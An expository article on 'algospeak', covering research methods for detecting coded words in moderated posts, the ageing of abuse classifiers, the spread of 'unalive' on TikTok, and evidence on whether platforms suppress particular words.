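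Magu and Luo (2018), in *Determining Code Words in Euphemistic Hate Speech Using Word Embedding Networks*, used embeddings to look for words in unusual contexts. In news articles, "google" occurs among words about business and software, so its embedding is far from those of most words in racist tweets, and its presence in such a tweet is unusual.

They assumed that a moderator knew one code, "skypes", and manually selected 850 tweets that used it hatefully. They kept only the nouns from these tweets, because the codes stood for groups of people. They removed words with an unpleasant ordinary meaning, such as "terrorist", since a reader couldn't tell whether the writer meant them literally. They also removed very general words like "people", the names of individuals, and words already associated with antisemitism.

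The researchers then built a network from the 1,129 words that were left. They linked two words if both had appeared in the same tweet, and recorded on each link how far apart the words were in embeddings trained on news. They ranked the words by eigenvector centrality, a measure that gives a word a high score if it has links to other words with high scores. Compared with a ranking by frequency, "Google" rose from 10th place to 1st, "skittle" from 23rd to 2nd, "yahoo" from 67th to 3rd and "bing" from 195th to 22nd. "Butterfly" rose from 459th to 215th, which is still too far down for a moderator to reach. The most central cluster in the network contained ten words, including five of the ten codes the researchers were looking for.

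Three of the missing codes had no embedding in the news model, so the method could not have found them. The others were easier to find because the campaigners often attacked several groups at once. Magu and colleagues had found "googles" and "skypes" together in 9.6% of the hateful tweets. A code that people used by itself would have had fewer links to help the method find it.

The answers to this test were also known in advance, and Magu and Luo didn't expect to find new codes in the tweets they studied, because journalists had already published the list. The Next Web's *Racists are using these code-words online to avoid censorship* (2016) reproduced it on 2 October, ten days after the call on 4chan. A moderator in September 2016 would first have had to discover one code and then find hundreds of hateful examples of it. Anyone who read that many of these tweets would probably have noticed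 the other codes.

### Filling in the blank

Word2vec gives each word a single list of numbers, whatever the word means in a particular sentence. The list for "pot" mixes cooking with cannabis, and if most of the sentences are about cooking, the list mostly reflects that meaning. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021) dealt with this in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* by starting from the sentence. (This is not the Zhu group that studied Weibo.) They used BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words from the words on either side.

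The moderator gives the program a large collection of posts and a list of plain terms for the forbidden subject, such as the formal names of drugs. The program finds every sentence that contains one of these terms and hides the term. Many of these sentences, such as "Why is it so hard to find ___?", are useless because almost anything could fill the blank. The program therefore keeps a sentence only if BERT, after further training on the same posts, ranks at least one plain term among the five most likely words for the blank.

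The program then calculates how well every other word in BERT's vocabulary fits the remaining blanks. For each candidate word c, it adds up the probabilities that BERT gives to c across all the remaining sentences m:

w(c) = Σ h(c, m)

The words with the highest totals are the suspected codes. "Pot" has a high total because people use it in sentences where "marijuana" would also fit.

To work out what a suspected code stands for, the program reverses the process. It hides a word such as "weed" wherever it occurs. One classifier throws out the sentences that don't seem to be about drugs, including those about gardening. Another chooses the drug name that best fits each remaining blank, and the program counts the choices as votes. In the researchers' illustration, "weed" gets 36,100 votes for marijuana and 4,200 for ecstasy. Nobody has to label training examples, because when the program hides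 a plain term, that term is the right answer.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on Reddit posts about drugs, posts about weapons from several sources, and posts from the social network Gab, where they looked for sexual terms. They checked the results against existing slang lists, including one the US Drug Enforcement Administration had compiled for police.

| | Drugs | Weapons | Sexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
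| Posts | 1,271,907 | 310,898 | 2,894,869 |
| Correct among the top 10 candidates | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| Correct among the top 100 | 36% | 20% | 19% |
| Magu and Luo's method, top 10 | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Magu and Luo's method, top 100 | 19% | 4% | 11% |
| Meaning identified at the first attempt | 20% | 33% | 32% |
| Meaning identified by random guessing | 3% | 11% | 8% |

These results are good for suggestions that a person will check, but much too poor for automatic blocking. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the slang lists were incomplete. The researchers checked ten of the drug candidates that had counted as errors, and only five were wrong. They couldn't measure recall, which is what share of the codes in the posts the program found, so the table doesn't show how many it missed.

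Many of these words may also not have been codes. "Pot" is the ordinary word on a drug forum, and Zhu and colleagues say they don't know whether anyone was trying to avoid moderation. They did test whether slang would lower scores from Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments. Replacing plain terms with slang lowered the average score from 0.21 to 0.18 for drugs and from 0.61 to 0.52 for sexuality, and hardly changed it for weapons. Their own program was weakest on hate speech, which had prompted much of the earlier work. It produced many false matches in a preliminary test, and they suspect this is because people use racial slurs loosely and interchangeably with swearwords, whereas "pot" always means the same drug.

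Unlike Magu and Luo, a moderator using this program doesn't need to know any codes, but does need to start with plain terms that people still use. If a platform bans "heroin" so effectively that nobody writes it, the program has no sentences to put blanks in. The moderator could borrow sentences from another site, although people may write differently there. BERT can only fill the blanks from a fixed vocabulary, so the program can find old words with new meanings but not new coinages like "seggs".

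The program also needs to see a code many times, so a term that two friends have used a dozen times would give it very little evidence. In testing, the classifier that matches sentences to drug names was right for only 24% of single sentences. Even with voting across sentences, the program identified only 20% of the drug terms at the first attempt. The wrong answers must often have agreed with one another, because if they had been scattered evenly over the other 32 drugs, the right answer would nearly always have won the vote.

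The programs did badly in later tests on harder material. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) looked for dog whistles, expressions with one meaning for the public and another for a political in-group. They gave each program a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection and scored it on finding the rest. The score, from 0 to 100, combined precision (the share of suggestions that were right) with recall, giving more weight to precision. Word2vec never scored above 5.9, and methods that fill in blanks never scored above 2.0. Newer terms, such as "jogger", a racist code from 2020, were harder to find. The test put Zhu and colleagues' method at a slight disadvantage, because Sasse and colleagues used language models that others had adapted to social media instead of training one on each collection. Their own system, which used large language models, did better but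 still reached only 4.6 on a collection of tweets.

*Impromptu Cybercrime Euphemism Detection* (2024) reports a 76-fold improvement over earlier methods on improvised drug terms. The gain is impressive, but the earlier methods must have done very badly. If a perfect score is 100%, they can't have scored more than about 1.3%.

### Last year's classifier

A moderator can rerun a search for codes every week, but a classifier keeps the associations it learned in training until someone retrains it. "Gammon", a word for ham, became a political insult in Britain. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues suggest in *Hatevolution* (2025) that classifiers miss such insults because their training data contains so many more examples of the older meaning.

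Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, measured the effect of time on five collections of posts. They trained classifiers on each collection in two ways. In one, they shuffled the posts, so that the training and test posts came from the same months. In the other, they trained on the oldest 70% of posts and tested on the newest 15%. They compared the results using F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

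F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over abusive and harmless posts, the classifiers that had to deal with newer posts lost this much:

| Collection | Period covered | Loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 16.9 |
| Italian, hate speech | 26 months | 9.7 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 0.8 |
| English, abuse and hate | 10 days | 0.5 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 0.7 |

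According to *HALTT* (2026), studies consistently find that hate speech classifiers do much worse on posts from a period far from that of their training data. The Chinese collection is a large exception. Jin and colleagues think this may be because of how people gathered the posts. The Chinese researchers had searched for general terms such as "feminism". The people behind the 33-month English collection had also searched for an Australian cooking show, and many of the later abusive tweets were about its contestants. Viewers often insulted one named Kat, for example, and a classifier trained on posts that didn't mention her couldn't have learned to associate her name with abuse.

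The newer English tweets were, if anything, easier to recognise than the shuffled ones. A general language model that the researchers hadn't trained on this collection scored 7.2 points higher on them, perhaps because they contained more swearing. Greater difficulty therefore doesn't explain why the trained classifiers did worse on the newer tweets. Most of their new errors were abusive tweets they missed. The share of abusive tweets that the best classifier caught fell from 84% to 40%, while the share of tweets it flagged that were actually abusive rose slightly.

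It is unclear how much of this loss came from new vocabulary and how much from new subjects. When Jin and colleagues deleted words connected with particular topics, the best classifier's loss shrank from 12.9 points to 9.7. This doesn't mean that topics explain a quarter of the loss and vocabulary the rest, because the deletions caught only some of the topic words and made the classifier worse on both tests. The gap narrowed because its score fell by 5.9 points on the shuffled tweets but by only 2.6 on the newer ones. The researchers blame mostly topics, and say that they didn't study other changes in language. The two causes also overlap, since "Kat" was both a new word and a new topic.

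An experiment by Di Bonaventura and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of vocabulary. They tested 20 models on 341 pairs of sentences that differed in a single word, with a recent coinage in one sentence and an older word with the same meaning in the other. Both sentences in a pair should get the same label, but six of the models labelled them differently in more than 10% of pairs, and the worst did so in 16%. New words therefore cause some errors even when the subject stays the same. These figures may be too low for deliberate codes, because the test used words like "doomscrolling", which were not coined to evade moderation.

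The same researchers scored the 20 models on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. Most got worse at identifying hateful posts and better at identifying harmless ones. For the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Much of this pattern probably comes from a drop in the share of hateful posts, though Di Bonaventura and colleagues attribute it to changes in language. One small model identified no hateful posts in any year, apparently because it labeled every post harmless. Its scores on harmless posts imply that about half of the posts were hateful in 2017, compared with about 29% in 2022.

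This matters because F1 on hateful posts falls when such posts become rarer, even if the model's error rates stay the same. GPT-4o's scores for 2017 are consistent with catching 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flagging 30% of harmless ones. At those rates, its F1 on the 2022 mix of posts would have been about 0.63. The change in mix therefore accounts for roughly four-fifths of the fall, leaving only a few hundredths for language, topics and everything else.

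Even a perfect measurement of how classifiers age would reveal little about codes, because most abuse isn't coded. If a new code appears in 1% of abusive posts and a classifier misses all of them, its recall falls by at most one percentage point, so it would still seem to engineers to be working well.

Retraining on recent posts helps. In *Time of your hate*, Florio, Basile and Patti (2020) found that an Italian model was very sensitive to the age of its training data, and that with a suitable time window it outperformed a traditional classifier using fewer labelled posts. But somebody has to label the recent posts, and a person who doesn't know the code will mislabel them.

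### How much of a code's life a list can cover

People often say that coded language changes faster than moderation can track. This is a claim about two lengths of time, and a simple model helps to show what it would take to test it. As an illustration, suppose that people use a code for T weeks and that a platform adds it to a list L weeks after its first use. The share of the code's life that the list covers is

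1 − L/T when L is less than T, and 0 otherwise.

A platform that takes two weeks to identify a new code word covers 80% of the word's life if it lasts ten weeks, a third if it lasts three weeks, and none if it lasts two. The same moderators can therefore look competent or hopeless depending on how long users keep a word.

In the model, people use a code equally often throughout its life. But if half of the uses come in the first two weeks, a list that covers 80% of a ten-week life covers only half of the uses. T is also fixed in the model, although a ban may be what ends a code. If people always drop a code one week after the platform lists it, a platform that takes nine weeks to list the code covers a tenth of its life, and one that takes one week covers half.

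In practice, T varies by platform and by code. On /pol/, the burst of company names lasted about four days. On Twitter, Magu and colleagues found that use of the codes peaked around 4 October, more than a week after the burst on 4chan had ended. News reports may have contributed, since The Next Web's article had come out two days earlier. The researchers found no new codes in the accounts that used the existing ones most, so the campaigners don't seem to have felt any need to replace them in the first month. Other codes have lasted far longer. Chinese users wrote "May 35th" for years, and misspelled tags were still spreading on Instagram two years after the ban.

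There is much less evidence about L. Journalists needed ten days at most to learn the company names, but the studies of that episode don't record when Twitter's or Google's software could recognise them, if it ever could. For the rude version of "heavenly dynasty" on Weibo, L was at least a few weeks, because some of the posts that the censors deleted were that old. T was longer, but the researchers stopped tracking the nickname before it fell out of use.

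For a reassigned word, L also has to include the time it takes to build something that works. Even if Twitter had read the whole list of company names on 2 October, it could not have used them in a keyword filter. It would have needed a classifier that used context, and people to label examples for it. A word that does go on a list can stay there after people stop using it as code. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) notes that outdated lists cause false positives as well as misses.

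None of these studies measured both T and L for the same codes on the same platform, so they can't show that codes change faster than moderation can track. A platform could test this using its own records of when each code appeared, when moderators listed it and when people stopped using it. It would have to exclude codes that nobody tried to stop. Instagram's misspelled tags, for example, were publicly visible throughout, so speed can't explain why they lasted.

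## TikTok and the spread of "unalive", 2020 to 2023

"Unalive" is probably the best-known word in English algospeak. Merriam-Webster's *unalive* traces its use for "kill" or "die" to creators on TikTok and similar sites who feared that moderators would remove their videos. But the verb began as a joke at least eight years before it became popular on TikTok.

### From a cartoon to TikTok

The adjective is older still. Grammarphobia's *To unalive, or not to unalive* (2024) found it in an 1812 book of Scottish songs, whose author doubted that any reader of taste could stay "unalive" to their melody. By 1905 a letter writer was using it to mean something like "lifeless", but neither sense involved killing.

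O'Toole (2025), in *Euphemism*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, found the verb "unalive" in a tweet of 6 August 2012. The writer complained that dizziness was "unaliving me" and added a winking face. Most histories start a year later, with an episode of the Disney cartoon *Ultimate Spider-Man* in which Deadpool, a mercenary, says he will "unalive" a villain and explains that he can't say "the k-word" out loud. The tweet can't have come from the cartoon, and there is no sign that the cartoon's writers had seen the tweet. Several people probably coined the word independently, since anyone who knows "un-" and "alive" can combine them.

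For the next seven years the verb was mostly a joke among people who had seen the episode. Know Your Meme's *Unalive* lists animated clips of the scene from July 2013, an Urban Dictionary definition from January 2015, and an August 2018 screenshot of the online game Roblox in which a character says "initiate unalive". The player may already have been avoiding a chat filter, but the screenshot isn't enough to tell.

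The earliest dated TikTok example of "unalive" in Grammarphobia's collection is from 10 January 2021, and its writer was exaggerating about being embarrassed. In early April, two people used the word in videos about their own suicide attempts. A year later, the videos had about 80,000 and 299,000 views. The linguist Nicole Holliday, quoted in Andrew's 2024 CNN report *The death of Nirvana's frontman is raw for many*, says that "unalive" became TikTok's default term for talking about suicide in 2021. The American Dialect Society named it the 2021 euphemism of the year.

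Aleksic told CNN that the change began when TikTok grew rapidly in early 2020. Death was a common subject during the pandemic, and users came to believe that TikTok was keeping videos about it out of people's feeds. This explanation is reasonable, but the first dated examples appear most of a year after the supposed cause. Earlier videos may have existed and disappeared. There is good evidence that the word spread on TikTok in 2021, but the evidence for 2020 is mainly Aleksic's account.

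### What creators could and couldn't see

TikTok says its main feed, For You, scores each video by how likely it estimates a particular viewer is to interact with it. The company also keeps some videos out of the feed because it considers them unsuitable for a general audience over 13. A low view count could result from a low score or from exclusion from the feed.

TikTok's written guidelines forbid kinds of content but don't list banned words. The linguist erynn young, who writes the name in lower case, argues in *@lgosp3@k* that this pushes users to censor themselves in advance.

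TikTok users also have more words to worry about than people who post photographs with hashtags, because a single video may contain speech, on-screen text, a caption and tags. According to TikTok's *Our approach to content moderation*, automated review looks at keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio. Creators who suspected that the software analyzed audio were right, although TikTok doesn't specify there which spoken words, if any, count against a video.

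In July 2021 TikTok (2021) announced that software would begin removing some videos at upload without waiting for staff review. Axios' *TikTok introducing more automation to video removals* (2021) reported a 5% false positive rate in tests. The word "unalive" had already been on TikTok for six months, so the announcement can't explain why Americans began to write it. Suicide also wasn't among the categories that Axios listed for automatic removal. The announcement may still have encouraged people to keep using the word, since it confirmed that software could now remove a video on its own.

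### Seven ways to change a word

"Unalive" is only one product of a much larger set of habits. The linguists Calhoun and Fawcett, in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (2023), describe how TikTok creators alter words that they think the company might censor. They compare the result to an avoidance register, a set of substitute expressions that a community uses around a taboo person or subject. They sort the alterations into seven kinds, which the following examples from Hughes and colleagues illustrate:

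| Strategy | Example | What the creator does |
|---|---|---|
| Nonletters | "le$bian" for "lesbian" | Puts a symbol in place of a letter |
| New sound patterns | "seggsy" for "sexy" | Softens the consonants in the middle |
| New uses of prefixes and endings | "unalive" for "kill" | Adds "un-" to a word that rarely takes it |
| Lexical replacement | "blank google docs" for white people | Names something else that is white |
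| Deliberate spoonerisms | "woke smeed" for "smoke weed" | Swaps the opening sounds of two words |
| Orthographic reanalysis | "leg booty" for "LGBT" | Builds new words around the letters |
| Sound and rhythm templates | "hydrophobic" for "homophobic" | Picks a word with a similar sound and the same stress |

Most of these contain clues to the original term. A reader who has never seen "leg booty" can notice the capital letters when someone writes it as "LeG BooTy", and the two halves of "unalive" more or less explain its meaning. Lexical replacement may give no clues, as with "accountant".

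Creators also combine the strategies, sometimes by accident. In *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (Yates, 2024), Calhoun describes how someone wrote "le$bean" for "lesbian" and TikTok's text-to-speech feature read it as "le dollar bean". A lesbian couple's video made the mispronunciation popular, and lesbian users adopted it as a name for themselves, by which point it was at least as much a shared joke as a disguise.

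Calhoun and Fawcett found that the practice had spread to posts at little risk of removal. TikTok users imitate one another's jokes and formats, and had begun altering words to be inventive, to comment on society or to signal their politics. A coded word is therefore weak evidence that its writer feared moderation. NPR's *From gr\*pists to nip nops, how self-censorship shapes the language of TikTok* (2025) similarly contrasts users who treat the codes as a game with others who feel they need them to describe their own lives. Calhoun told Yates that the people who expressed the most fear came mainly from marginalised groups, but that TikTok publishes no statistics showing whose posts it suppresses. Users' fear does not establish whether TikTok penalised the words they avoided.

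### What nineteen creators believed

*How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) reports interviews with creators about why they changed their words. In June 2022 the researchers compiled a list of 70 coded terms from news articles and social media. They searched TikTok for videos that used each term in its coded sense and messaged 198 of their creators. Nineteen agreed to an interview. They were aged 19 to 32, lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, and had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers.

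Because the researchers found participants through their use of coded words, the interviews can't show how common algospeak was or what other creators thought of it. The researchers also excluded videos showing violence, crime or extremism, so the participants were mostly people who covered legitimate subjects and risked losing an audience.

For three of the 70 searches, TikTok showed no videos, only a reminder of its guidelines or the number of a crisis line. Two of these terms were puns on a phrase for suicide, and the third was a respelling of "weed", so TikTok had recognised some of the codes people were using to avoid moderation. It hadn't blocked searches for "unalive", and the researchers found videos that way, including one about suicide awareness. Perhaps the company had noticed that many people used the word for that purpose, or perhaps it just had not yet blocked it. A blocked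 search doesn't show that TikTok removed the videos.

Most of the creators thought TikTok looked for keywords in captions, hashtags and on-screen text, so they altered written words more often than spoken ones. Several suspected it also checked their speech. One said TikTok had deleted a video's entire soundtrack after she named a sex toy, and a sex educator had started whispering anatomical terms.

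These beliefs were based on notices from TikTok as well as falling view counts. Most participants had been told that videos they considered harmless broke a specific rule, such as the ones against harassment or nudity. One participant made educational videos about sexual assault. TikTok removed a video in which the word "harassment" appeared in full, apparently because it treated the video as harassment, but left up videos on the subject when the creator partly disguised the word. Such notices are better evidence than a drop in views because they show that TikTok acted, but they don't show that a particular word was the reason.

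Creators can easily draw the wrong conclusion from trial and error. One participant said TikTok had suppressed a video about LGBTQ issues ten times before it circulated on the eleventh attempt, by which time it contained a lot of algospeak. The algospeak may have made the difference, but creators who keep changing a video until it succeeds tend to credit the last change, even if the earlier attempts failed for some other reason.

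Three of the creators thought that people often mistook an unpopular video for a suppressed one, and one of them said algospeak might be a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". The same person credited algospeak with keeping many videos online. These opinions are consistent, because someone can believe that TikTok removes videos for their wording without believing that it secretly hides them.

Many participants also thought that TikTok was learning the codes. A sex educator expected the software to recognize "seggs" if people used it often enough, and others had moved on to emoji and gestures. One participant considered "unalive" safer than a respelling because it was an entirely new word, while another thought it was now so well known that TikTok would soon treat it like the words it replaced.

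### Classrooms and a museum wall

By July 2023 people were also saying "unalive" out loud, where there was no moderation software to avoid. CKPGToday's *Online, 'unalive' means death or suicide* (2023), an Associated Press article, quotes a teacher in New Jersey whose pupils complained "I feel so unalive" when they lost their phones. Many of them were learning English, and she said they knew "unalive" but not "suicide", so they can't have been using it to avoid the more direct word. A therapist in Washington had heard clients use it and similar euphemisms in conversation.

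The evidence from schoolwork is less direct. Aleksic told reporters that teachers had told him about pupils' essays on Hamlet "unaliving himself". An Instagram user had joked "to unalive or not to unalive" in February 2022, so a few of the pupils may have been joking too. But Aleksic heard similar stories about essays on *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, and school counsellors told him that some pupils preferred "unalive" to other words for death.

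In 2024 the word appeared on a sign at Seattle's Museum of Pop Culture. *Museum criticized for Nirvana exhibition saying Kurt Cobain 'un-alived himself'* (Mouriquand, 2024) reports that many fans found it disrespectful and evasive. According to a second placard that a visitor photographed, the exhibition's guest curator had chosen the word as "a gesture of respect" towards people who had died because of mental illness. A later photograph appeared to show new wording, "died by suicide". The museum didn't answer CNN's questions, so this account of the sign relies on visitors' photographs.

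Both sides of that argument had some basis in how people used the word. Truthdig's *‘Unalived’ by a Thousand Cuts* describes it as a substitute for "suicide" alone that had widened by 2023 to cover murder and other deaths. Dated examples suggest that it covered killing earlier than that. Deadpool used it to mean killing somebody else, and the American Dialect Society's definition for 2021 included both "suicide" and "kill". TikTok users mostly used it for suicide for a while, but the other meanings stayed in use.

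The joking tone isn't new either. It appeared in the 2012 tweet about dizziness, and Merriam-Webster quotes someone in 2025 whose grandmother "almost unalived" them for forgetting to buy bread. On TikTok, the word also gained a sincere use, first among people who wanted to discuss suicide without losing their audience and then among people who found the word gentler. The euphemism treadmill usually starts with a polite word that becomes unpleasant, but "unalive" started as a joke and became polite for some speakers, while others still heard it as a joke.

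### Just mascara

In January 2023 a man said in a TikTok video that he once gave a girl mascara, and that she and a friend then tried it "without my consent". The actor Julia Fox commented that she didn't feel bad for him. "Mascara" had another meaning on TikTok, and users accused her of belittling a sexual assault. Business Insider's *Julia Fox apologized for not knowing TikTok's alternative meaning of 'mascara'* quotes her explanation that she thought one girl had taken his mascara and lent it to another. Passionfruit's *Julia Fox’s ‘Mascara’ Flop Highlights Problems With ‘Algospeak’ for Creators* reports that the video has had more than 8.8 million views.

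Journalists who explained the code disagreed about what "mascara" meant. Document Journal (2023) defined it as sex or a penis, Passionfruit as a sexual experience or relationship, and the Associated Press as sexual assault. The Associated Press definition is probably wrong, because in the video the words "without my consent" convey the assault, and "mascara" indicates only the kind of act.

Fox's error was natural because her reading made complete sense. Someone who meets "unalive" for the first time notices an odd word and can ask about it, but someone who hears about borrowed mascara has no reason to suspect a second meaning. The video did carry a hashtag about sexual assault awareness, but Document Journal notes that many people skip hashtags because creators often add irrelevant ones to attract viewers.

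TikTok's personalised feed makes this kind of mistake more likely. Document Journal points out that a code may be everywhere in one person's feed and absent from another's, and many users said they had never heard of "mascara" before the controversy. The man's regular followers may have shared enough context with him to understand, but the feed also sent his video to millions of strangers. The episode frightened some autistic users because it showed that reading a code literally could lead to an accusation of condoning rape.

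One way to reduce the risk is to respell words instead of replacing them. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle publishes in 32 languages. Its audience development manager, Erika Marzano, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that her team uses symbols, numbers and asterisks. The team avoids alternative words because they may be specific to one language or group. But software can undo a respelling more easily, and respellings can also confuse people who rely on text-to-speech, as "le dollar bean" shows.

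### Help that is harder to find

The same alterations can separate people who need support from the people offering it. Hughes and colleagues accept that a platform has reason to ban death threats, but argue that banning every mention of death or trauma makes it harder for people in crisis to find others with similar experiences. In *#SEGGSED*, Knight makes a related complaint about sexual violence. She found TikTok users disguising even the phrase "sexual assault".

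Suppose a woman whose brother has died by suicide searches for other bereaved families using the word "suicide". A video that says "unalive" throughout may not appear unless the search software connects the two words. She could find it if she knew the code, but she may have had no reason to learn it. None of these researchers measured how often this happens. Creators who use the code believe that a video using the plain word wouldn't reach her either.

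Coded language can also hide that someone is in danger. When the American Dialect Society chose "unalive", Visual Thesaurus' *Evasive Maneuvers* noted that people were using the word to get past software that could have alerted someone that the user was in crisis. A TikTok search can lead to a crisis line, for example, but only if the company has recognised the wording.

According to Northeastern University, TikTok users can set their own keyword filters for comments on their videos. Someone who blocks "suicide" because the subject is painful will still see "unalive", even if the commenter meant only to evade TikTok's moderators. She can add "unalive" to her list, which will work for as long as people keep using it. She can't do much about a code that changes every month, and blocking a code word like "mascara" would also block comments about real mascara.

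Abbreviations can help readers filter out a subject when everyone uses the same ones. Hughes and colleagues point out that some common abbreviations, such as "SA" for sexual assault, come from content warnings that people wrote so that others could avoid a subject.

### Whether it is worth it

Linguists tend to admire algospeak. Hughes and colleagues call the strategies creative and say they show how much people know about their own language. To make a spoonerism, for example, a speaker has to know which sounds to swap. Calhoun also sees a social benefit, because people who use a form that depends on an earlier joke or a group's slang show other members that they have something in common.

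Some people who work with the young also see a benefit in "unalive". The therapist quoted by the Associated Press worries that avoiding direct words for suicide and sexual assault can add to silence and shame, but she thinks the substitutes make conversation possible on social media. The New Jersey teacher had mixed feelings, and hoped that a struggling pupil might find it easier to ask for help using the newer word. Holliday, by contrast, thinks that censoring "suicide" makes the word seem more powerful. These are informed opinions, but none comes from a study of whether young people who say "unalive" are more or less likely to seek help.

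The creators Klug and Yurechko interviewed were less enthusiastic than the linguists. Five said their audiences found algospeak funny, and one comedian liked using it to surprise people. But six, including the comedian, said these benefits didn't make up for the frustration of having to use it. The sex educator who expected TikTok to start recognizing "seggs" complained of spending more time dodging "this little community guidelines bot" than making anything useful.

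## Whether platforms suppress the words people avoid, 2022 to 2026

Creators who resent using algospeak may not need it. Many of them say they lose viewers when they use plain words, while at least one platform executive has dismissed the lists of dangerous words as rumours. Both could be right, because creators can lose viewers by using a plain word even if it isn't on any list.

### Two accounts of a lost audience

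Creators usually cite a fall in views as evidence of suppression. According to The New Daily (2023), they claimed that they lost much of their audience when they named the pandemic, so some wrote "Backstreet Boys reunion tour" instead. Creators also suspect that platforms suppress inoffensive words. PBS, the American public broadcaster, describes creators who think TikTok hides videos that promote other sites, so they tell viewers to click the "blink in lio" instead of the "link in bio".

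Creators have better grounds for suspicion than a fall in views, which has many possible causes. In 2019 the news site Netzpolitik published leaked documents showing that TikTok's moderators deliberately suppressed videos featuring disabled people and other marginalised groups. Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, write that the practice seems to have continued despite the criticism. The documents concerned people rather than words, but they confirmed that TikTok had followed an unpublished rule.

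Ungless and colleagues also cite a 2021 survey of several platforms by Haimson and others. Black and trans users reported losing posts about their own lives that followed the rules. Conservative users also lost many posts, but usually for hate speech or misinformation that the rules forbade. These are users' own reports, but they are more specific than complaints about view counts, because it is clear when a post has been removed.

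Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, gives the clearest statement of the platforms' position. Its users often write *mi*, the word for rice, when they mean money. Douyin's vice-president, Liang Li, called such terms "just rumors being spread around", in a statement quoted in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026). He blamed unofficial guides that list supposedly sensitive words, and said that the restrictions apply only to e-commerce. Douyin officials have also said they can moderate sensitive words even after people alter them. If they are right on both points, altering a word never helps, because the original was either allowed already or can be moderated anyway.

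Douyin has the records that could settle the matter, so a denial without them is weak evidence. A company can also truthfully say that a word isn't on any list while its software shows videos containing that word to fewer people. Ungless and colleagues suggest that a recommendation system might learn to hold back videos by LGBTQ creators because they resemble earlier videos that drew many negative reactions. No employee would have to decide on this or even know about it.

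Plainly worded videos may also be less popular because viewers find emoji and unexpected spellings more interesting, as Grierson (2026) suggests in *Say what?*, an opinion piece for a Canadian student newspaper. She adds that, according to TikTok, the algorithm doesn't flag "explicit references to mature or complex themes" unless a user has turned on restricted mode. That account is incomplete, since TikTok also says it keeps some videos out of its main feed as unsuitable for a general audience.

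### What a fair test would need

Creators' own trial and error can't show whether a platform suppresses a word, because too much else changes between videos. A researcher could test this better by making pairs of videos that differ only in their wording and randomly assigning the versions to accounts. The 2015 Weibo experiment did something similar with written posts, but it measured whether posts stayed up, while the dispute about TikTok is mostly about how many people see a video.

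To test Grierson's explanation, the researcher would also need a harmless subject, such as pencils:

| | Plain wording | Altered wording |
|---|---|---|
| Video about bereavement | A | B |
| Video about pencils | C | D |

If people just enjoy odd spellings, B should beat A by about the same ratio as D beats C. If the software penalises plain words for death, B should beat A by a larger ratio.

The test would also have to be big, because view counts vary so much. For a simple comparison of two versions, the number of videos needed for each is roughly

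n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the spread of the logarithm of views and δ is the size of the loss on the same scale. The other two numbers give an 80% chance of detecting a real loss and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Suppose σ is 1.5, which means that about two-thirds of videos get between a fifth of the typical number of views and four and a half times that number. To detect a word that halves a video's audience, the researcher would need about 74 videos of each version. To detect a 20% loss would take about 710 of each, or almost four years of work for a creator who posts once a day. Adding the pencils doubles the number needed in every cell.

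View counts alone still wouldn't show whether the software or the audience caused the difference. The researcher would also need to know how many people the platform had shown each video to before anyone could react. If both versions were shown to similar numbers of people at first and the plain one then fell behind, viewers probably liked it less. If the plain one was shown to fewer people from the start, the software was limiting its reach, perhaps because it predicted that viewers would be bored. Only the platform could confirm whether a moderation rule was involved.

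### Two hundred thousand film summaries

Zhao measured how often creators alter their words in a type of video popular in China, but didn't test what Douyin suppresses. In these videos, a narrator retells the plot of a film over clips from it, with captions fixed into the picture. Zhao collected 200,913 of these videos from 96 YouTube channels. At least 73 of the channels also operate on Douyin, generally with a much larger following there, so their creators probably wrote the captions with Douyin in mind.

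The narrators say the plain word aloud and alter only the caption, usually by replacing a Chinese character with the first letter of its pronunciation. In a summary of *The Hobbit*, the second character of the word for "elf" became an "L". Zhao used a language model to find likely alterations, then checked every result by hand. The resulting dictionary of 2,067 altered terms leaves out emoji, missing characters and substitute words like *mi*, so the totals are too low.

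About 79.8% of the channels altered words, but only 15.1% of the videos contained an altered term. The rates varied by subject:

| Subject | Altered | Written plainly | Share altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 356,856 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 105,741 | 4.2% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 167,343 | 3.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 542,289 | 3.2% |
| Police | 8,391 | 255,548 | 3.2% |
| "Most", "first" and similar words | 10,082 | 554,101 | 1.8% |
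| Money | 2,677 | 240,813 | 1.1% |

In these figures, creators usually used the plain word. Even for killing, they did so more than 94% of the time. They wrote such words more than 350,000 times, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had all believed that one plain "kill" would get a video suppressed. The fear seems to be strong in a minority of channels and weak or inconsistent in the rest. The figures don't show that plain words are safe on Douyin, because Zhao collected the videos from YouTube and had no record of how each one did there.

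Some Chinese creators check their scripts with commercial tools that are supposed to identify risky words. Zhao restored the original wording in a 5% sample of the captions and ran it through two of these tools, Cizhua and Check51. The creators clearly weren't just following the tools' warnings. Together, the tools flagged only 61 (35.7%) of the 171 terms that creators had altered. Most of their warnings, 947 from Cizhua and 3,116 from Check51, were about words that creators had left unchanged.

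The 35.7% may understate the overlap between the tools' warnings and the words creators alter. The 171 are presumably distinct terms rather than separate uses, because a 5% sample of the nearly 90,000 alterations should contain thousands. The tools covered common words better. For 19 of the 20 terms that creators altered most often, at least one tool had a warning about that word or a related one.

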